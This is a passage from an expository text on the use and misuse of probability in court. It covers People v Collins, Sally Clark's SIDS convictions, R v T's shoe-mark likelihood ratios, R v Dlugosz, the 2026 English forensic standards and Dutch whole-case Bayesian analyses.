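Subtracting the second from the first gives the probability that two or more couples fit. Since the witnesses had seen one such couple, the court divided the result by the probability that at least one fits. If *p* is 1 in 12 million and *N* is 12 million, the answer is (0.632 − 0.368) ÷ 0.632, or about 42%. The court concluded that the prosecutor's figures implied a more than 40% chance that another couple in the area matched the description.

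That conclusion depends heavily on *N*. The probability is about 4% with 1 million couples and about 12% with 3 million, and it passes 40% only when *N* exceeds 11 million. The court wrote that it "soon exceeds 4/10", and supposed that there were more than several million possible couples, partly because one person can belong to many.

The chance that a second couple exists is also different from the chance that the Collinses were innocent. Suppose that 1 million couples were equally likely to be the robbers before anyone considered the description, and that the likelihood ratio was 12 million. The odds of guilt would then be 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. With 12 million couples, the odds would be even. If the figure had been sound, the description could therefore have been strong evidence, though far weaker than "1 in 12 million" makes it sound. Correcting only for the moustache reduces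 the 92% to 75%, so the independence error was serious by itself.

The court in Collins said it saw no inherent incompatibility between law and mathematics, although the best-known line of its judgment calls mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society". The court did not rule on what a proper use of mathematics would be.

### Squaring 1 in 8,543

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons. Christopher died in December 1996 at 11 weeks and Harry in January 1998 at 8 weeks. The pathologist, Alan Williams, first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection but changed his mind after examining Harry. In November 1999 a jury convicted Clark of both murders by a majority of ten to two.

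Roy Meadow, a paediatrician who testified for the prosecution, gave evidence about sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), the label for a baby's sudden death that remains unexplained after a full investigation. He used a large government-funded study that was about to appear. It gave a SIDS rate of 1 in 8,543 for families with none of three risk factors: a smoker in the household, no earned income, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. The Clarks had none. For the chance of two such deaths, Meadow squared the rate:

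1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

He added that, with about 700,000 births a year in Great Britain, this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National horse race four years running.

The once-a-century claim was wrong even if the squaring was right. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) pointed out that the 1 in 73 million applied only to families like the Clarks, but the 700,000 births covered all families. The study's rate for all families was about 1 in 1,300. Squaring that gives 1 in 1.7 million, which by Meadow's method would mean a double cot death every two or three years.

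The Royal Statistical Society (2001) had already said publicly that squaring the probability was valid only if SIDS cases arose independently within families, an assumption that had to be justified with data. Nobody had justified it at the trial, and the Society saw strong reasons to expect that the cases would not be independent, because unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely.

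Campbell, Hall and colleagues (2008), in *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)*, show how the dependence arises. They sorted families by the study's three risk factors, with rates from 1 in 8,543 for families with none to 1 in 214 for families with all three. They assumed that within each group a second death was independent of the first. Even so, their model gives a risk of 1 in 679 for the next baby in a family that has lost one, about twice the average risk of a first death. The risk is higher because the first death is evidence that the family belongs to a high-risk group, and the next baby will usually be born into the same circumstances. The first death does not cause the second.

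Meadow's rate already allowed for those three factors, so his squaring would be correct if there were no others. But suppose that 1 in 100 families like the Clarks has an undetected genetic condition that raises a baby's risk to 1 in 200, and that the average risk across all families like the Clarks is still 1 in 8,543. The chance of two deaths is then about 1 in 4 million, roughly eighteen times Meadow's figure. The study warned that its figures took no account of other factors that run in families. The jury saw the table without this warning, although Jem Berry, a defence expert and one of the study's editors, told them that simple squaring was an illegitimate oversimplification.

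How much one cot death raises the risk of another in the same family is still disputed. The mathematics magazine *Plus* reported an estimate by the mathematician Ray Hill that siblings of cot death victims are 10 to 22 times more likely than average to die the same way. But in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007), the philosopher Neven Sesardic quotes several SIDS researchers who found little or no increase in risk for later siblings, and adds that bereaved parents may take extra care, which would lower the risk. He thinks a fourfold increase is about the most the evidence supports, which would put the chance of two cot deaths in a family like the Clarks at 1 in 18 million. Campbell and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how large the increase is, if there is one.

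Sesardic is right that independence is a question for medical research that statisticians could not settle by reflection. But this doesn't justify the testimony, because the prosecution relied on independence and gave the jury no evidence for it.

The 1 in 8,543 figure was itself uncertain. In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, prepared for Clark's appeal, Dawid guessed from the published figures that it might rest on as few as four deaths. If so, the true rate could easily be three times higher, making the squared figure about 1 in 9 million. The researchers had also chosen the three risk factors because they best separated the cases in the same data, so the rates would probably be less accurate for other families. Dawid thought it hard to rule out a figure of 1 in a million for two deaths.

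### How likely is double murder?

Dawid thought all this mattered less than the court's failure to ask what the figure was for. Two deaths in one family are very improbable on any explanation, as he showed by applying Meadow's method to murder. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring 14/649,489 gives about 1 in 2.2 billion, so by the reasoning at trial the jury could have excluded murder even more firmly than SIDS. Dawid did not offer this as an estimate, since squaring is no more reliable for murder than for SIDS.

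The correct method compares the explanations. Dawid supposed, for illustration, that 1 family in 5 million loses two babies to SIDS and 1 in 15 million loses two to murder. Of 150 million families, 30 would lose two babies to SIDS and 10 would lose two to murder. If these are the only possibilities, the probability of murder is 10/40, or 25%. Medical evidence then changes the odds. If the signs found on the bodies had a probability of 1 in 20 given murder and 1 in 100 given SIDS, their likelihood ratio would be 5, and the odds of murder would rise from 1:3 to 5:3, a probability of 62.5%. The Royal Statistical Society also said, without giving numbers, that the relative likelihood of the two explanations is what matters.

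When the Court of Appeal dismissed Clark's first appeal in 2000, it accepted some criticism of the statistics but said the precise figures were unimportant, because the prosecution's broad point was that repeated cot deaths are very rare. Dawid's illustration shows why that is wrong. Double SIDS is very rare whether its probability is 1 in 73 million or 1 in 5 million. But if double murder has a probability of 1 in 15 million, the first figure makes murder about five times as likely as SIDS, while the second makes SIDS three times as likely as murder.

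Scholars disagree about whether SIDS or murder was the more likely explanation before the medical evidence is considered. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) notes that Dawid's and Hill's analyses both favoured SIDS. Sesardic argues that they undercounted murders, because some killings are recorded as cot deaths. Recorded cot deaths far outnumber recorded infant murders, so reclassifying even 10% of them more than doubles the murder rate. With that correction, a single SIDS death is still 5.6 times as likely as a single murder, but the risk of a second death differs greatly between the two explanations. A baby living with a parent who has already killed undetected is in serious danger, and Sesardic uses a probability of 0.1 for a second murder, taken from an article whose author thought it almost certainly too high. Hill's estimate was 0.0078. The following combinations,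 which all use Sesardic's ratio of 5.6 for the first death, show how the answer depends on this choice and on the disputed risk of a second cot death.

| Risk of a second SIDS death | Probability of a second murder | More likely before the medical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 0.1 | Murder, by about 25 to 1 |
| Four times the first | 0.1 | Murder, by about 6 to 1 |
| Same as the first | 0.0078 | Murder, by about 2 to 1 |
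| Four times the first | 0.0078 | SIDS, by about 2 to 1 |

Nobody has good data for either quantity. The statisticians were right that the jury needed a comparison, but these figures are too uncertain for it to have settled much. Sesardic takes no position on whether Clark was guilty.

### Why the court quashed the convictions

Clark's convictions were overturned because of undisclosed test results, not because of the statistics. Williams had sent samples from Harry's body for microbiological tests, and the laboratory found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* at several sites, including the cerebrospinal fluid, which is normally sterile. He did not tell the lawyers on either side or the other medical experts. Clark's supporters found the results in the hospital's records after her first appeal failed.

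At the second appeal in January 2003, a pathologist testified that an overwhelming infection had probably killed Harry, and an infectious disease specialist disagreed. The judges found both equally impressive but did not have to choose between them, because the pathologist's opinion might reasonably have led the jury to acquit. The Court of Appeal's judgment, *Clark, R v* (2003), therefore held that the conviction for Harry's murder was unsafe. The conviction for Christopher's murder could not stand either, because the evidence about his death would not have supported a murder verdict on its own.

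The judges heard only brief argument on the statistics, but were sure that the evidence should not have gone to the jury in the way it did. They thought it very likely that 1 in 73 million "grossly overstates" the rarity of two such deaths. They also suspected that the racing comparison had a major effect on the jurors, even though the trial judge had warned them that courts do not convict on statistics. If the parties had argued the point fully, the judges would "in all probability" have treated the statistics as a separate reason to allow the appeal.

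Their own wording also had this problem. They wrote that if one death was not SIDS, the chance that the other was a SIDS case was 1 in 8,543. But that is the chance that a newborn baby will die of SIDS, which is much lower than the chance that a baby who has already died was a SIDS case. In the next paragraph they correctly said that the figure cannot show the cause of an individual death.

The statisticians' comparison also left out explanations such as the infection. The Royal Statistical Society described the jury's choice as SIDS or murder, and Dawid's example excluded other causes for simplicity. But the medical witnesses largely agreed that Harry's death was not a true SIDS case, and several would have recorded the cause as unascertained. The explanation that mattered on appeal was a natural illness that neither side had known about at trial. The two deaths might also have had different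 causes, and the jury had to return a separate verdict on each. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes a later Bayesian network of the case with variables for bruising and signs of disease in each child. Harry's test results would have belonged in such a network, but no calculation could have included them while Williams kept them to himself.

### The last explanation left

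Williams had described finding a cause of death as a process of elimination that leaves a short list, sometimes of one item. In criminal cases, failing to find a natural cause is a weak basis for inferring guilt. According to the LCCSA note on *R v Cannings* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that even three sudden unexplained infant deaths in a family did not necessarily mean that someone had deliberately harmed the children. Civil courts, where the standard of proof is only the balance of probabilities, have also dealt with reasoning by elimination.

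In *The Popi M* (1985), a ship sank in calm weather in the Mediterranean after water entered through a hole in its side. To recover from their insurers, the owners had to prove that a peril of the sea had caused the loss. They suggested a collision with a submerged submarine, and the insurers suggested wear and tear. The trial judge, Thomas Bingham, who later presided over the second appeal in *R v Adams*, thought the submarine extremely improbable, but he rejected the insurers' theory and found for the owners.

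The House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed him. Lord Brandon said that a judge should not follow Sherlock Holmes's maxim that once the impossible has been eliminated, whatever remains must be the truth, however improbable. A judge does not have to choose between the parties' theories, and may decide that the party with the burden of proof has not met it. The maxim also works only when all the relevant facts are known, and here they were not, because the ship lay too deep for divers to inspect the hole. Lord Brandon also thought it defied common sense to find that an extremely improbable event had probably happened.

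A submarine collision is extremely improbable on any given voyage, but so is sinking in calm weather, so the collision has to be compared with the other possible causes. Suppose that wear and tear is excluded, that a submarine collision had a probability of 1 in a million, and that causes nobody had thought of had a combined probability of 3 in a million. The submarine would then be 25% likely to be the cause. If the unknown causes came to only 1 in 10 million, it would be about 91% likely, and Holmes would be right. Lord Brandon's point about the missing facts is therefore his strongest reason, because a judge who knows so little about the hole cannot assume that the list of causes is complete.

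*Nulty v Milton Keynes* (2013) concerned a fire at a council recycling centre. The main possible causes were a cigarette end discarded by an electrical engineer, an electrical fault and arson. The trial judge found that the cigarette caused the fire, and the Court of Appeal upheld the finding. But Lord Justice Toulson rejected any rule that the least unlikely explanation must be the true one. After eliminating the others, a judge must still ask whether the remaining explanation is more likely than not to be true. If three explanations had probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the first would be the most likely but still unproved.

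Toulson said that a past event either happened or did not, so it makes no sense to give it a 25% chance of having happened. On that view, the posterior odds of guilt in *R v Adams* would be meaningless. People who use Bayes' theorem this way reply that the percentage measures what someone knows about the event, which can be uncertain even after it is over. Toulson's rule about elimination does not depend on which view is right.

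### Tribe's critique of trial by mathematics

*Trial by Mathematics* (1971), published three years after *Collins*, was the most influential argument against numerical proof. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, wrote it in reply to Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who had proposed that experts show jurors how Bayes' theorem applies to identification evidence. Their example was a palm print on a murder weapon. Tribe accepted that the theorem is valid, but thought using it at trial would make verdicts less accurate and damage things that trials are meant to protect.

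On accuracy, Tribe expected evidence with a number attached to overwhelm evidence without one. A juror who hears that only 1 person in 1,000 has a print like the one on the knife may forget to ask whether the defendant handled the knife innocently or was framed. His other objections would apply even if jurors calculated perfectly. To state prior odds, jurors must assign a probability to guilt at the start, which Tribe thought incompatible with the presumption of innocence. A jury that convicts at a stated probability of guilt also openly accepts a stated chance that the defendant is innocent. Finally, he feared that the public would lose confidence in verdicts based on calculations it could not follow.

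The usual reply is that *Collins* and *Clark* are poor evidence against using probability in court, because people applied it wrongly in both cases. The errors were elementary and can be corrected with probability theory. Aitken and Taroni conclude that lawyers and courts should learn the basics of statistics instead of treating it with suspicion. The Royal Statistical Society asked that only qualified statisticians present statistical evidence.

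This reply is right about the arithmetic, but it does not refute Tribe's prediction about accuracy. In *Clark*, an editor of the study told the jury that the squaring was illegitimate, and the judge told them that statistics should not decide the case, but the appeal judges still suspected that the number had a major effect. It is also unclear whether courts would now stop a similar error. English judges now have 26 factors for assessing whether expert evidence is reliable. However, Legal Futures' *Similar miscarriage of justice to Sally Clark case "could still occur"* reports that Charles Feeny, a barrister, and Carolina Stamboulid, who runs a scientific consultancy, think judges and advocates may lack the technical knowledge to spot the flaw.

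Correct arithmetic also does not address Tribe's worry that jurors would knowingly accept a chance of convicting the innocent. The prosecutor in *Collins* asked jurors to accept that chance, telling them that an innocent person might occasionally be convicted under his approach but that life would be intolerable if they refused to take the risk. He also called proof beyond reasonable doubt a hackneyed and misunderstood idea.

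## The shoe-mark formula in R v T

In *R v T*, a forensic scientist calculated a likelihood ratio for shoe marks at a murder scene but gave the court only a verbal equivalent, "moderate degree of scientific support". The jury therefore never heard the number, whereas the juries in *Collins* and *Clark* heard numbers that should have been kept from them. On 26 October 2010 the Court of Appeal quashed T's conviction. It criticised the scientist's data and his failure to disclose his method, and its remarks about Bayes' theorem alarmed forensic scientists in other fields.

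### How the examiner reached "moderate support"

After arresting T, the police found a pair of size 11 Nike trainers in his house. The examiner, Mr Ryder, worked for the Forensic Science Service (FSS), a government-owned company that did laboratory work for the police. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) explains that he compared the hypothesis that T's trainers made the marks with the hypothesis that some other shoes did. If T's trainers made them, a match was practically certain. The likelihood ratio for each feature was therefore 1 divided by the proportion of other shoes that would also match.

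Ryder began with the sole pattern. The FSS kept a database of 8,122 shoes that had come into its laboratories, and 20% of them had this pattern, which gave a ratio of 5. For size, a trade database showed that 3% of shoes were size 11. That would give a ratio of 33, but a mark does not reveal the exact size of the shoe, so Ryder raised the proportion to 10% and used a ratio of 10. He had no database for wear. He judged that the wear on the trainers excluded about half of the shoes with the right pattern and approximate size, a ratio of 2. The damage to the soles excluded hardly any others, so its ratio was 1. The combined ratio was

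5 × 10 × 2 × 1 = 100

Multiplying the proportions is valid only if each one refers to shoes that already match on the earlier features. Ryder's figures for wear and damage meet this condition, because he asked how many of the remaining shoes each feature excluded. It is less clear whether the size figure does. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who defended the ruling in *Bayesianism Not Banned in Britain* (2011), could not tell whether the 3% applied to shoes with this pattern or to shoes in general. The difference was probably small, since Nike's figures for the pattern also put about 3% of pairs at size 11.

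The FSS had a standard scale for turning likelihood ratios into words.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Weak or limited |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

A ratio of 100 is on the border between two grades, and Ryder chose the lower one. His report left out the proportions, the formula, the ratio and the scale, although he had written the calculation down the day before. He explained that FSS examiners did not normally include such details, and that he had used the calculation only to confirm an opinion based mainly on experience. A juror who heard "moderate" could not know that it meant a ratio between 10 and 100, or that the scale had four higher grades.

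The calculation came to light after the trial. The Forensic Institute's *Commentary on the case of R v T on footwear mark evidence* (2011) describes how Allan Jamieson, who advised the defence on the appeal, found the formula on a working paper in the case file. The Institute argues that a defence expert who only skims such a file can easily miss the basis of an opinion.

### Different figures in cross-examination

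The jury heard some statistics, but not the ones Ryder had used in his formula. T's lawyers suggested to him that the pattern was common, because Nike had supplied about 786,000 pairs with it between 1996 and 2006. Ryder replied that people bought about 42 million pairs of sports shoes a year, or nearly 300 million over seven or eight years, so this pattern was a very small proportion of the total. The trial judge repeated the figures in his summing-up.

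The defence's question had backfired. On the sales figures, only 0.26% of shoes had the pattern, instead of 20%, which raises the ratio for the pattern from 5 to about 380. The table keeps Ryder's ratio of 2 for wear and varies the other two figures.

| Shoes with the pattern | Shoes of matching size | Combined ratio | FSS phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (FSS database) | 10% | 100 | Moderate |
| 20% (FSS database) | 3% | 333 | Moderately strong |
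| 0.26% (sales) | 10% | About 7,600 | Strong |
| 0.26% (sales) | 3% | About 25,000 | Very strong |

Shalizi calculates a ratio of 13,200 from the trial figures but doesn't show his steps. Pattern and size alone give roughly that number, so he may have left out wear. The choice of data greatly affects the result. If a juror began with odds of 1 to 1,000 that T's trainers had made the marks, Ryder's ratio would raise the probability to 9%, and the highest ratio in the table would raise it to 96%.

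The sales figures were also less suitable because they covered different periods and left out counterfeits and pairs sold through the Foot Locker chain. Redmayne and colleagues add that the shoes that most often leave marks at crime scenes are not the ones the general public buys most. The FSS database of shoes from people suspected of offences may therefore have been a better guide to what another culprit would have worn. The jury heard only the sales figures, which were worse for T and probably less relevant than the FSS figures in the examiner's notes. The Court of Appeal treated this discrepancy as a serious reason to doubt the conviction.

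### The ruling by paragraph

The court began its discussion of the data with the principle that a calculation is only as good as the figures in it (paragraph 80). It said that nobody could know the frequency of the pattern accurately, and that fashion, discounts and local supply could make a shoe common in one area and rare in another (paragraphs 81 and 82). It dismissed the FSS database as too small, because people buy 42 million pairs of shoes a year (paragraph 84). It concluded that examiners could not realistically use a formula to calculate probabilities in most footwear cases (paragraph 86). The result would have only a "verisimilitude of mathematical probability".

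The court also objected to secrecy, and that objection would hold even if the data had been perfect. In paragraph 108 it called it "simply wrong in principle" for an expert's report to omit how he reached his conclusion. The court did not blame Ryder, who had followed FSS practice. But it held that it was contrary to open justice to form opinions for a jury using likelihood ratios that were not disclosed for debate in court.

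In paragraph 90, the most controversial passage, the court said that earlier cases had already ruled out Bayes' theorem and likelihood ratios except for DNA and "possibly other areas where there is a firm statistical base". Ryder had not used Bayes' theorem. *If shoe fits you must not calculate it* (Kaye, 2012) points out that he stopped at the likelihood ratio and never assigned prior odds. The court relied on *R v Adams*, but Redmayne and colleagues reply that *Adams* did not concern how experts form their own opinions. They also consider *R v T* binding only for shoe marks, since no other kind of evidence was before the court.

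In paragraphs 73 and 74, the court set out what examiners may say instead. It thought that saying the shoe "could have made" the mark described this evidence more precisely than "moderate support". An examiner might go further if, for example, the size or pattern was unusual, but had to make clear that the opinion was subjective and should not call it "scientific".

In paragraph 91 the court expressly left open how experts should use likelihood ratios where there is a sufficient database. If such a database existed for footwear, an examiner might be able to give a statistical opinion much as DNA experts do, though the court doubted whether the examiner could go any further. The court didn't say how large or representative the database would have to be. Shalizi, who otherwise supports the judgment, thinks it is fair to criticize the court for this omission, because hardly anyone except a forensic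 laboratory would collect such data, and a laboratory is unlikely to collect it without knowing what the courts would accept.

### A threat to logic or a refusal of invented precision

Berger, Buckleton and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence evaluation*, feared that people would read the judgment as opposing the principles of logical interpretation. Many forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers had signed a position statement about this. The statistician James Curran, who signed a protest against the ruling, writes in StatsChat's *The use of Bayes' Theorem in jeopardy in the United Kingdom?* (2011) that these principles require an expert to consider at least one alternative to the hypothesis in question and to compare the two as a likelihood ratio does, given the circumstances of the case. Morrison (2012), in *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court*, adds that the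 framework does not depend on databases.

This argument is strong because an examiner who has poor data, or is forbidden to use the ratio, still has to consider how often other people's shoes would match. A match means little if most shoes would. The court's preferred phrase, "could have made", leaves out how common such a match would be. Redmayne and colleagues show the danger with the case of Barry George, whom a jury convicted of shooting the television presenter Jill Dando. Police had found a particle of firearm residue in his pocket. On appeal it emerged that the particle was as likely to be there if he had not fired the gun as if he had, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. An expert could truthfully have said that it "could have come" from the shooting, and jurors would probably have thought that this counted against him.

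Shalizi begins his defence by pointing out that the court accepted statistical evidence where the data support it, so newspapers were wrong to report that it had banned Bayes' theorem. He then cites Mr Lewis, the FSS's principal scientist for interpretation, who accepted that examiners kept numbers out of their reports because of concern about the accuracy and robustness of the data. Shalizi infers that examiners relied on trained judgment and worked backwards to figures that satisfied the office. There is no direct evidence that Ryder did this. But if the numbers were too unreliable to show a jury, it is hard to explain why they were reliable enough to select a phrase that the FSS defined by numbers.

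He also points to the problem of the reference class, which is the choice of group in which to count. The frequency of a shoe may differ between all shoes sold in Britain, shoes sold in one city, and shoes worn by that city's burglars. DNA scientists could justify their choice with population data, but nobody had comparable data for shoes. He also accuses the FSS of neglecting base rates, since Ryder gave a likelihood ratio without prior odds. This criticism is weaker, because the prior odds are for the jury and an expert who leaves them out is not neglecting them.

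Redmayne and colleagues read the judgment charitably, taking its difficult paragraphs as an objection to unreliable data rather than to likelihood ratios as a way of reasoning. They welcome the court's insistence on disclosure but argue that the court asked the wrong question about the data. Data too poor for one conclusion can be adequate for another, so the court should have asked whether Ryder's figures could justify a claim as restrained as "moderate support".

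Going by his numbers, they could. The main doubt about the database is whether its 8,122 shoes resembled those of other possible culprits. Its size matters less, because a random sample that large would have made the 20% accurate to within about one percentage point. Even in the worst case for the prosecution, where every other possible culprit wore this pattern, the pattern would have a ratio of 1, and size and wear would still give 10 × 2 = 20, which is "moderate" on the FSS scale. The phrase is therefore much less sensitive to the disputed figure than the ratio is. But the 20 still includes a rough allowance for size and a guess about wear, and a juror would want to know whether "moderate" meant 20 or 100.

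### An opinion without its calculation

In paragraph 95 the court allowed a footwear examiner to draw on experience to give a more definite opinion than "could have made", but not to use a likelihood ratio or other formula to reach it. Ryder could therefore have given much the same opinion from experience, but not by calculation. Redmayne and colleagues reply that experience is also data, held in the expert's memory where nobody can inspect it. A written calculation lets a second expert check each factor and helps examiners use terms such as "moderate" and "very strong" consistently. They warn that examiners might keep calculating but conceal it, which would defeat the court's own demand for openness. The Open University similarly notes that people could see a mistake in Ryder's reasoning only because he had written it down.

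The court's position has some merit. Jurors may discount an opinion that an expert admits is personal, but take "100" for a measurement without realising that part of it is a guess. That risk is a good reason to control what the jury hears and to insist that the expert label the guesses. But paragraph 95 controls how the expert thinks as well as what the jury hears, and the risk is a poor reason for that.

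The distinction soon became hard to maintain. In *South, R. v* (2011), decided less than five months later, a footwear examiner had testified that marks on envelopes at a burgled house gave "moderately strong support" for the prosecution, one grade above Ryder's phrase. He had worked in the field since 1982 and said he met this type of shoe in only 2% of his cases. The Court of Appeal held that his evidence complied with *R v T* because he had based it on experience. Yet a frequency of 2% gives a likelihood ratio of 50 for the type of shoe, and his phrase came from the same kind of scale as Ryder's. Defence counsel also told the judges that the examiner had explained the phrase as meaning a probability well over 50% that the defendant's shoes made the marks. If he did, he made the same mistake as in the prosecutor's fallacy, and an open calculation would have made it easier to see.

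### DNA opinions without statistics in R v Dlugosz

In *Dlugosz, R. v* (2013), the court considered whether experts could evaluate DNA evidence without statistics. Burglars had tied up and gagged an 83-year-old woman in her London home, and she died of hypothermia. The police found tiny amounts of DNA on two chisels. The sample from one chisel's handle was a mixture from at least three people, and it contained every component of Kuba Dlugosz's profile. The experts on both sides agreed that they could not calculate a match probability because they could not tell which components came from the same person.

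The prosecution's expert testified from experience that it was "rare" for all of a person's components to appear in such a mixture by chance. The defence's expert preferred "somewhat unusual". Dlugosz and the appellants in two similar cases argued that without statistics a jury could not judge how much weight to give such opinions. The court disagreed, citing *R v T* as authority that an expert may give an evaluative opinion without a statistical basis if it has another sufficiently reliable basis. It upheld Dlugosz's convictions. Sir John Thomas delivered the judgment, as he had in *R v T*.

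The court required the expert's report to set out the relevant experience in full and identify the features of the profile that make an opinion possible. If the defence objects, the judge must examine both. The jury must then be told very clearly that the opinion has no statistical basis and is less helpful than ordinary DNA evidence. These requirements apply the disclosure principle of *R v T* to experience, so they are stricter than the treatment of the examiner in *South*.

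The court's reasons for thinking such opinions reliable are less convincing. It took the similarity between "rare" and "somewhat unusual" as a sign that experienced scientists could give useful opinions of this kind. But nobody had established what either phrase meant. If one meant 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 20, the experts would have differed fiftyfold. The defence's expert had published simulations in which a non-contributor's whole profile turned up in a three-person mixture about once in 6,500 trials, though apparently with larger amounts of DNA than in this case. The court also knew of an experiment in which 17 DNA scientists examined the same mixed profile and reached varying conclusions. It accepted that this showed there was no objective standard, but said subjective evidence could still be admissible.

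The prosecution's expert had also set out two hypotheses, that Dlugosz's DNA was present and that it was not, and said the results supported the first to a degree he could not quantify. The court found this unhelpful and said "rare" was enough. But "rare" describes only how probable the match is if Dlugosz's DNA was absent. The court preferred to do without the comparison with the other hypothesis, which Curran's first principle requires. In one of the other two appeals, the trial judge had excluded a statistical analysis by David Balding, the statistician who had criticised the *Adams* decision, while the jury heard an opinion based on experience.

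### The English standards in 2026

Forensic science in England and Wales now has a statutory regulator. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), a code of practice approved by Parliament and in force since 2 October 2025, covers footwear mark comparison. The regulator's guidance, which has the same main title, *Forensic science activities* (2026), was published on 26 January 2026 and gives the detailed advice on opinions. A laboratory that departs from the guidance doesn't automatically breach the code, but it must be able to show how else it has met the code's requirements.

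In *R v T*, the then Regulator had advised the court that the approach used for DNA was justified throughout forensic science, and the court disagreed. The 2026 guidance adopts the Regulator's position. Experts who evaluate evidence must compare at least one pair of competing hypotheses, and a numerical likelihood ratio is the preferred way to express the result when there are enough data. The guidance includes collections of sole patterns in its list of data that experts may use.

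It also meets much of the court's complaint about false precision by matching the form of the answer to the quality of the data. If the data set is relevant, good and large enough, the expert reports the ratio to two significant figures, or one if it is below 10. If the data are limited but another expert can inspect them, the expert gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", along with a verbal phrase. An expert relying only on experience describes the comparison in words and says that other experts might differ. If an opinion combines these sources, the expert reports it in the form used for the least precise one. Nobody should infer a number from a verbal phrase.

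The disclosure rules are close to what the court wanted in paragraph 108. A report should state the hypotheses, the background information and the reasoning, and, where required, the data and their origin. If a contested probability comes from an unpublished data set, the other side's expert should be able to inspect the data. Experts should also say when a probability is subjective, and word their reports to guard against the prosecutor's fallacy.

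Under this guidance, Ryder would have had to disclose the 20%, the 10% and his judgment that wear excluded half of the remaining shoes. Because that last figure came from experience, he would have described the strength of the whole comparison in words instead of reporting a ratio of 100. The guidance prefers a numerical ratio when the data are good enough, but it cannot overrule the Court of Appeal, so a footwear examiner who reports one may still face an objection based on paragraph 86 of *R v T*. The examiner would then have to persuade the judge that the data are now sufficient, and the court in *R v T* did not define what counts as sufficient.

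## Bayesian analyses of whole criminal cases in Dutch courts

Opinions like the one in *R v T* are routine in the Netherlands. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) has reported its findings as likelihood ratios, in words or numbers, since about 2005. When an NFI examiner writes that a match is "much more likely" if the suspect's shoe made the mark, this means 100 to 10,000 times more likely on the institute's published scale. Dutch courts accept such opinions about single findings. Since 2015 they have also received whole-case analyses, Bayesian calculations that cover the main hypotheses and all the important evidence in a case. The courts declined to rely on these analyses in every published ruling up to October 2025.

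These rulings are the closest legal precedent for a probabilistic argument about an entire body of evidence. In the Netherlands, professional judges decide guilt and give written reasons, so we know some of the reasons the argument did not persuade them. Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, describes the Netherlands as apparently the only country with case law on such arguments. *R v Adams* comes close, since Donnelly's calculation covered nearly all the evidence. But the English court was mainly concerned with jurors' use of the method, while the Dutch courts asked whether an expert could apply it reliably.

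### Two reports for the prosecution

In 1993 somebody killed a woman in her son's restaurant in Breda. Courts convicted three young men and three young women, known as the Breda Six, mainly because the women had confessed. One of the women withdrew her confession during the first appeal, and the men always said they were innocent. The Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case in 2012 because of doubts about the confessions.

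For the new trial, the prosecution submitted an 80-page analysis by Frans Alkemade, an atmospheric and climate physicist. He estimated a 99.7% probability that at least one of the six was involved. The court appointed Henry Prakken, who studies legal argument and artificial intelligence, to assess the report. Alkemade's reports were not public, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from Prakken, who criticised them. In *A new use case for argumentation support tools*, Prakken (2018) acknowledges that his part in the dispute may have biased his account.

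Even if the figure was right, it was the answer to an easier question than the one before the court, which had to convict or acquit each person separately. If exactly one of the six had been involved and nothing distinguished them, each would have had only a 17% chance of being the culprit.

The second case concerned a series of small fires in Oosterland, a town of 2,400 people, over six months in 2013. The trial court acquitted the suspect in 2014 because it found the two main testimonies unreliable. On appeal, with 16 fires still at issue, the prosecution submitted a 79-page report in which Alkemade gave a probability of at least 99.8% that the man was involved in several of them. Again, this probability did not establish which fires he had set.

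According to Probability and Law's *The use of Bayes in Netherlands appeal* (2015), Alkemade had earlier analysed a drug trafficking case for prosecutors and told them there was not enough evidence to convict.

### Multiplying as if the evidence were independent

Both reports used the same formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Each LR is the likelihood ratio of one item of evidence, assessed without considering the others. The formula is commonly called naive Bayes, though Alkemade preferred "linear Bayes". It is correct only if the items are conditionally independent. The general version, called the chain rule, assesses each item given all the earlier ones.

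Prakken and Meester (2017) point out in *Bayesiaanse analyses van complexe strafzaken door deskundigen* ("Bayesian analyses of complex criminal cases by experts") that items of evidence in one case are usually not independent. For example, if one security camera has recorded a suspect at a certain place, a second camera there is more likely to have recorded him too.

A few such overlaps would considerably reduce the probability of 99.7%, which corresponds to odds of about 332 to 1. If one item with a likelihood ratio of 10 merely repeated another, removing it would leave odds of about 33 to 1, or 97%. Removing two such items would leave 77%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published a corrected calculation.

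Prakken found a less obvious form of double counting in the prior odds, which Alkemade set using quite specific evidence from each case. The later likelihood ratios should then have taken that evidence as given too, unless it was independent of the rest. Alkemade did not adjust the ratios or argue that the evidence was independent.

### Where the probabilities came from

Knowing how to combine likelihood ratios doesn't qualify someone to estimate them. In the Breda case, Alkemade had to assess rigor mortis, hair and blood traces, statements from suspects and anonymous informants, and statistics on how often members of different ethnic groups confess. Prakken objected that Alkemade, a climate physicist, had no expertise in any of these areas, so his estimates were worth no more than any other intelligent person's.

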